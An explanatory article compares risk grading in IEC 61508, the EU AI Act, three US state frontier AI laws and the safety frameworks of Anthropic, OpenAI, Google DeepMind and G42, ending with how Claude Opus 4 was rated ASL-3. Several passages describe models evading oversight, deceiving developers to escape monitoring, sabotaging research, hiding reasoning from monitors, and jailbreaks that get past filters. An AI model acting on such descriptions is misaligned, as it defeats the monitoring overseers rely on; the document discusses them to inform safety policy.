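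Engineers estimate whether a device meets the strictest figures by combining the failure rates of its parts, which they know from thousands of identical parts in service. Watching a single device would take too long, because one failure in 100 million hours is one in about 11,000 years.

This doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy fails in the same way. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes working methods for software, such as reviews, tests and coding rules, instead of a separate failure rate. These methods become stricter at each level. The failure rate claimed for a device that contains software depends partly on the assumption that good methods leave few serious mistakes. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

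### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has four risk tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* calls unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Much as ISO/IEC do, the Act defines risk by probability and severity, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. But lawmakers decided which uses belong in the upper tiers and wrote them into the Act, so nobody calculates a probability to put a system in a tier.

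A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. It entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. As of December 2026, the rules apply as follows:

| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading workers' emotions; "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell the system for this purpose or use it this way | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for nudification apps |
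| High-risk | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, records, human oversight and other controls | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most video games | No new duties | – |

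The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the two new dates. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies whose generative systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking the output as AI-made in a form that computers can read. The ban on nudification apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began on the same day. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

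The tiers grade each use of a system rather than the system itself. An employer may not use AI to read emotions in the workplace, but emotion recognition elsewhere can fall into the high-risk tier. Likewise, using a language model to summarise a meeting may bring no special duties, while using the same model to rank job applicants may bring many. The tier depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions and advertising. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a model's safety depends on its context, so they would presumably approve of this approach.

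The tiers also match Crawford's levels only loosely. The high-risk tier resembles Crawford level 2 because it requires trained oversight and careful records. The prohibited tier looks like Crawford level 1, but many of its bans have little to do with how carefully people use the system. A social scoring scheme that a government ran with great care and perfect accuracy would still be illegal, because its purpose is harmful.

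A system whose use is on the EU's high-risk list can still fall outside the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or basic rights. The provider makes the first judgement about this, and therefore about how much care its product needs. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment (Council of the EU, 2026).

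The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models because they have no single intended purpose. All providers must document their models and respect copyright, and stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, though the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must test them for risks, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

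These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office took up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

The calculation threshold grades a model regardless of how it is used. The number of calculations used in training is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of words and word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion words and fragments, would need about 6 × 10^25 calculations, six times the European threshold.

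The EU AI Act does not say which abilities make a model too dangerous to release. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks providers to define their own risk tiers in measurable terms. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the danger from theft or misalignment can begin during that period.

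### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further in regulating models that only the developer's own staff can use. Their laws share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They cover "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenues above $500 million. The model in the example above would fall below the 10^26 threshold.

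All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

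The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which makes marginal risk part of the law. Another foundation model (the legal term for a broadly trained, adaptable AI model) doesn't count as a source, so a company can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by saying that a rival's model gives the same advice. This avoids part of the problem Ziosi and colleagues found with using a competitor's model as the baseline.

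California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. The word "may" means that a company needn't have levels at all. The bill also sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

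New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words about thresholds, in the final text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S8828. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
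| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year, from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury has a shorter deadline of 24 hours.

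The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but the law, rather than the company, would have set the limit. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, dropped this rule. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

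The three laws require companies to keep safety promises that the companies write themselves. None of the laws sets a level of danger at which stricter safeguards must begin, and none bans any model, unlike a proposed federal ban on superintelligence. Letting companies write their own promises could encourage vague ones, because a commitment to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. But the laws forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that materially changes its framework, for example by lowering its standards, must publish its reasons within 30 days.

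### What AI scales have and lack

AI scales follow the basic structure of the older systems, in which each grade determines a set of precautions, but they are based on much less evidence about failures. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, and developers replace their models so quickly that one model's record may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave.

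The state laws will produce some data, since California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous summaries of incidents every year from January 2027. But the legal definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. For example, if a thief copies a model's weights, the theft doesn't count until somebody is hurt. The definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

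Developers have an advantage over chemical engineers because they can run the same test on a model thousands of times at little cost. But a test result is not a failure rate like those in IEC 61508. A valve that failed one time in 1,000 would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and its failures would be more or less random. A filter might also miss only one in 1,000 harmful requests in a test, but a criminal can search for the one that works and then use it every time, so the filter might stop almost every amateur and hardly any experts.

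The older systems also rely on outsiders. For SIL 4 functions, IEC 61508 calls for an assessor from an independent organisation, and the American government inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms. Illinois will introduce outside audits for AI developers in 2028. The auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, the developer may not tie their pay to the result, and they must see the unredacted documents. They will judge whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's other requirements. They don't have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level, so they could give a clean report to a company whose thresholds were much too high.

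The older systems mostly grade hazards that change slowly. Tuberculosis bacteria will be about as dangerous next year as they are now, apart from some drug resistance, so a laboratory can keep the same rules for years. But a developer can change an AI system in an afternoon by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The laws require new reports for substantially modified models, but each developer defines "substantially" in its own framework. The calculation thresholds may also become outdated as developers learn to get more ability from less computing. California requires its Department of Technology to review every year, starting by January 2027, whether its threshold of 10^26 calculations is still appropriate.

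## What do AI companies' risk scales require at each level?

The American state laws let developers choose the thresholds, so the levels are in the companies' documents. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, in February 2025. Each company can revise its scale whenever it likes, and every scale that has been through several versions has changed considerably.

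Each scale sets a capability threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold, and a rule for what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold called High for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights to a stated standard and put safeguards against misuse in place. Until it has done so, it may keep developing the model but may not release it.

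The companies' scales cover very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three state laws have much lower thresholds, so an attack that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but not as a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Partly for this reason, both OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for their legal duties.

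### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In Anthropic's first policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and the protections it needed. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which might describe how to make a weapon but were no more useful for this than a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels to be defined later.

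This was like using one number for a microbe's risk group and for the laboratory that handles it. A single dangerous ability would move the whole model up a level, even if it was otherwise harmless. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). From then on, an ASL was a group of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. ASL-3 combined a deployment standard to prevent misuse by customers with a security standard to prevent theft.

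Anthropic moved further from a single scale of levels in March 2025. It dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built a model at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to the threshold for one dangerous ability and far from the threshold for another. Two months later, the company put ASL-3 into effect for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had established whether the model had reached the threshold.

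Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now uses ASLs only to label the protections its existing models have, and no longer defines safeguards for future models by level. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this approach.

ASL-3 is still the most important label in practice. Its main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) reproduces plans that combined the classifiers with three other layers of defence. The company would vary its controls according to who was using the model, examine conversations more slowly afterwards, and quickly patch new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some trusted users can be exempted from the classifiers after a background check. Anthropic also pays outsiders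 to find jailbreaks.

To prevent theft, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to model weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model, from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of amateurs getting weapons advice, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it would not justify the same exclusion for a model that a foreign government badly wanted.

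### Anthropic's thresholds and the "strong argument"

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| Threshold | A system reaches it when | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
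| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team developing a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Report on the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
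| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. The same model might be below the threshold in a homework app and above it inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors. At least for this risk, then, a company scale reflects Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context.

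The threshold for automated research is the hardest to define precisely. One part of it concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so an 81-fold gain in a single year would count as a doubling. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace and AI doubled it back to normal, this part of the threshold would not apply, though the other part, about replacing the company's researchers, still could. Anthropic's reason for excluding steady progress is that the threshold should detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

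Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations because it sees safety as a collective problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore plans only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its competitors do. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to have adequate safeguards whatever competitors did, and to pause if it didn't have them.

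For known weapons, Anthropic's plan and recommendation are nearly the same, since it expects to meet the recommendation continuously. For new weapons, there is a gap between them. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but thinks the industry will probably need security close to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. SL4 should withstand most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. For automated research, the recommendation is that even the chief executive should be unable to use a model to cause a catastrophe. The plan mostly consists of work such as research projects and better logs, and Anthropic could finish all of it without achieving that outcome.

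All four recommendations call for a strong argument, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed the controls for each level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that no model had yet. A list can also leave gaps. A company can follow a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights and still lose the weights through a flaw in its cloud software. To argue that thieves are unlikely to succeed, the company would have to address the cloud software too.

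It is harder for an outsider to judge whether a company's argument is strong than to check whether it has carried out a list of measures, because experts may disagree about the argument. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks that third parties, probably including governments, should eventually judge the arguments. At present, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. It must get outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, requests it.

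This gives the company a lot of discretion, but it also has to disclose more than before. In its reports, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. These rules are closer to the older idea of tolerable risk than a list of controls is, because the company must say what risk it is accepting and for what benefit.

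### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk. The April 2025 version has only the top two, which are now thresholds of ability:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI grades | Risk, before and after safeguards | Ability, with safeguards assessed separately |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
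| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | For a Critical model, safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development too |

OpenAI said it removed "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in practice. This is a little surprising, since medium had been the highest risk level allowed for release.

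Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, and that the 2025 version of its scale divided safety experts. The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. In one of OpenAI's 2023 examples, a model scores "high" for persuasion, safeguards lower the score to "medium", and the company releases it. In the 2025 version, the label describes what a model could do without its safeguards, so a High model stays High after release.

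The top level changed more. In 2023 OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards, except for work to make it safer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the new rule, which requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. Part of the old ban survives in the table of thresholds, where OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them ends that halt, but development still requires sufficient safeguards.

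Both versions allow development to continue with good safeguards, and differ mainly in how OpenAI judges those safeguards. In 2023 it planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards and see how far the score fell. It later called this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would score low on such a test, even if a criminal could quickly get around the refusals. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to measure each safeguard separately and set the level of effectiveness it must reach.

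OpenAI doesn't publish a general minimum for those levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praised the new structure but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't address the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems fair, because a SIL 3 cut-off valve may fail at most once in 1,000 times, but OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean one failure in 100 or one in a million.

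The OpenAI document is more specific about what the company has to show about its safeguards. For misuse, the company can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. For misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot cause the harm on its own, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, that overseers would catch it, or that the model lacks the necessary access. "Care" in the sense of Crawford's scale could include any of these, whether they depend on the users, the model or its surroundings.

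OpenAI requires different safeguards in different areas. At the High threshold, a model that could help with biological weapons needs protection against theft and misuse. A High model in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale, since it might break out of the company's controls. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only stricter security. That seems too little, because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to sabotage that research. However, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment as a possible further requirement for High models in any area, in connection with research on how long models can act without human direction.

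OpenAI also moved some of the thresholds. In 2023 a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon, but in 2025 the same ability was only High. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, but in 2025 it only had to do so in many well-protected critical systems. For self-improvement, a model is now Critical if it matches a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. For example, an advance that would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so a model would probably reach it earlier, though the companies measure from different baselines.

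OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules. A year later, it published a second scale, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained that the new document showed how its practices met Californian and European requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anyone looking up how OpenAI rates a model may therefore need to check which scale the rating uses.

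Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes some allowance for competitors. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but safeguards could still weaken gradually if each company stays only slightly more protective than a competitor that keeps weakening its own.

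### OpenAI's unfinished revision

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, on 1 September, but as of early December 2026 OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework.

Two weeks before that rating, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Parts of what the new version might contain have since appeared in separate posts. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework. It wanted developers to document the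 safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped safeguards by stage, with isolated test environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

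The August post best illustrates what safeguards during development involve. OpenAI now isolates any program that runs code written by a model, so that one break-in should not give access to the internet or the company's other networks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. That is considerable extra computing for a company racing its competitors, and a vague standard would make it easy to cut.

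### Google DeepMind and G42

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), mark where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no countermeasures. Most CCLs are single thresholds rather than successive levels. Version 3 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets one for each of three kinds of misuse: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, meaning the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so the companies evidently disagree about whether this ability belongs on a scale of severe risks.

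Google DeepMind has two critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each CCL. It recommends level 2 for the misuse CCLs, which should stop most professional criminals acting opportunistically, level 3 for the lower research CCL, and level 4 for the higher one. Stricter security for the research CCLs makes sense because a thief could use a model that automates research to develop all the other dangerous abilities.

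Google DeepMind runs tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). If a model reaches one, staff must prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve the case before the model is released. For the research CCLs, large-scale internal use also requires a safety case. The company treats misalignment more tentatively. It watches for models that can understand their situation and evade simple oversight well enough to undermine human control, and its first safeguard is to monitor the reasoning that models write down. This safeguard will weaken if models learn to do the same reasoning without writing it down.

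Google DeepMind, too, warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* starts from thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and has two scales of safeguards, each numbered from 1 to 4 with 4 the strictest. Other companies could usefully copy this arrangement. Deployment Mitigation Levels protect against misuse by people who use the model. At level 2, for example, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably by jailbreaking it. Security Mitigation Levels protect the model's weights from theft, and the upper levels should withstand government-backed thieves.

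Separate numbers for security and deployment safeguards are useful because a model can need much more of one than the other. A powerful model that only a few researchers use might need very strong protection against theft but hardly any filters. Anthropic's ASL-3 also had a separate standard for each, but under a single number.

Under the two scales, G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the deployment level the model needs. If it can't achieve the security level, it must pause further development of the model's abilities. The security rule is stricter because a thief can take the weights before release, while filters matter only once people can use the model.

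### How the company scales compare with Crawford's

The company scales mostly grade abilities or safeguards, while Crawford's grades the care that people need to take. They can still be set side by side if the comparison allows for safeguards as well as abilities:

| Crawford level | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: no one can do serious harm | ASL-1 of 2023 (close) | None | None | None |
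| 3: safe unless used recklessly or maliciously | ASL-2 of 2023 (loose) | Below High (loose) | Below every CCL (loose) | Level 1 on both scales (loose) |
| 2: safe only if used very carefully | ASL-3 protections (fairly close) | High or Critical, with sufficient safeguards (fairly close) | At a CCL, with an approved safety case (fairly close) | Levels 2 to 4, if G42 achieves them (fairly close) |
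| 1: no one can use it safely | A threshold for which nobody can make a strong argument (loose) | Critical, while no safeguards are sufficient (loose) | At a CCL, while no safeguards are adequate (loose) | A required level that G42 cannot achieve (loose) |

The ASL and Crawford scales run in opposite directions, and ASL-3 is closest to Crawford level 2, not level 3. Almost anyone may have a technology at Crawford level 3, but Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models whose weights it is trying to protect from theft.

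Even the match with level 2 applies only to the company. For the public, who use the model through a filtered chat window, the service is closer to Crawford level 3, or level 4 if the filters work very well.

The matches with Crawford level 3 are loose because companies base their thresholds on severe harm. A model below all of OpenAI's thresholds could still delete a television series or help a fraudster steal people's savings, so not every such model belongs at Crawford level 4. Such a model might not even belong at level 3, since an agent with too much access can do serious damage when its user is merely inexperienced.

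At the other end, "Critical" sounds like Crawford level 1 but means something different. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first Critical model, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI evidently believed it could take enough care to make the model safe to use, which would put the model at Crawford level 2. Someone who thought those protections were inadequate could accept the Critical rating and still put the model at level 1.

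None of the four companies has a level for models that nobody should ever build. The last row of the table describes inadequate safeguards, which could be improved. This fits Crawford's account of level 1 as a judgement about what people can do safely today, but the companies respond differently. G42's rule requires a pause in development when protection against theft is inadequate. It would not require a pause for a misaligned model that was well protected against theft, although people who put advanced AI at Crawford level 1 worry most about misalignment.

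## How is an AI system assigned to a level, and how reliable is the rating?

To rate a model, a developer identifies a possible catastrophe, sets a capability threshold for it, and designs tests for that threshold. The developer also has to allow for what the tests may have missed before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Each step takes judgement, and the developer is usually rating its own product.

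### The steps

A threat model describes how a harm could come about. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines the company's threat model for weapons. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently depends on one or more especially difficult steps. An AI model would help mainly by guiding somebody through a long project. Supplying single facts would matter much less, since anyone can look up facts such as the formula for sarin, a nerve agent. The company therefore tests models on long tasks as well as on knowledge. It keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid encouraging anyone, so outsiders cannot check how well the tests fit them.

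Next, the developer has to turn the threshold into test scores. Anthropic's threshold was significant help to people with a basic scientific education, which no exam measures directly. On some tests, the company set two cut-offs. A score below the lower one is evidence that the model hasn't reached the threshold, and a score above the higher one is evidence that it has. If the score is in between, the company needs to look further.

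The tests also have to bring out the most a model can do. Companies test versions without safeguards, because a refusal looks much like an inability to answer. They also give the model search tools and scientific software, and allow it several attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gave the model's average score on a set of biology questions as 45%. Counting only the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 81%. Anthropic thought the average was the better measure because an attacker would have no way to check which answers were right.

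Attackers may later find better prompts or tools, so developers also leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to set its size. Instead, testers had to try as hard as a real attacker would and estimate informally how much future progress would add.

The October 2024 policy also changed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, the model needed the stricter safeguards, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

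### Why Claude Opus 4 got ASL-3 protections

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

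The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided the second score by the first to get an "uplift" of 2.53. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, for an uplift of 1.70. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but the trial was too small for such a narrow result to be reassuring. If the true scores were 24% and 68%, the uplift would be just over 2.8. The reported margins allowed for much larger errors than that, at 13 percentage points either way for both groups. At the extremes, the uplift could have ranged from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), though errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely.

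This trial could provide evidence that a model was safe, but it could hardly have shown that one was clearly dangerous. The upper cut-off was an uplift of 5, and with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. The company also had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that meant a gap of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either.

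Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | Below 50%: short of the threshold; above 80%: evidence of crossing | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 (five attempts allowed) | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
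| Designing virus DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Specialists who questioned the model for three days found that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

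Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored between the two cut-offs on both virology tasks (55% and 63.5%), but Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3. That seems reasonable given Sonnet 4's lower uplift and the specialists' milder findings, but another company could have decided differently based on the same scores.

"Cannot rule out" was enough for Claude Opus 4 partly because leaving out safeguards that are needed could do far more damage than applying ones that aren't. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss if it has crossed and lacks the stricter safeguards, and *C* the cost of applying them. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth applying whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of $10 billion for *L* and $10 million for *C*, that means any probability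 above 1 in 1,000, so a company that waited until the model had probably crossed would act far too late.

The precaution was also fairly easy to take. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after an earlier model came closer to the threshold, partly because it expected to need practice with them. It could return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if further tests showed that those were sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added safeguards because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The rule is much harder to follow if the next set of safeguards doesn't exist yet, since the company may have to hold the model back because of an unclear result.

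A precautionary rating also gives only limited information about what a model can do. The ASL-3 label on Claude Opus 4 did not mean that the model could help a novice make a weapon, because a model just short of the threshold would have received the same label as one well past it.

### Why the automated-research threshold is hard to test

A two-day trial cannot show whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a baseline gain of 9 times a year would have to become about 81 times. The threshold is the baseline squared, so it is very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true baseline is 7 times a year, the threshold is 49, and if it is 11, the threshold is 121. An observed gain of 80 times would be far past the first threshold and well short of the second.

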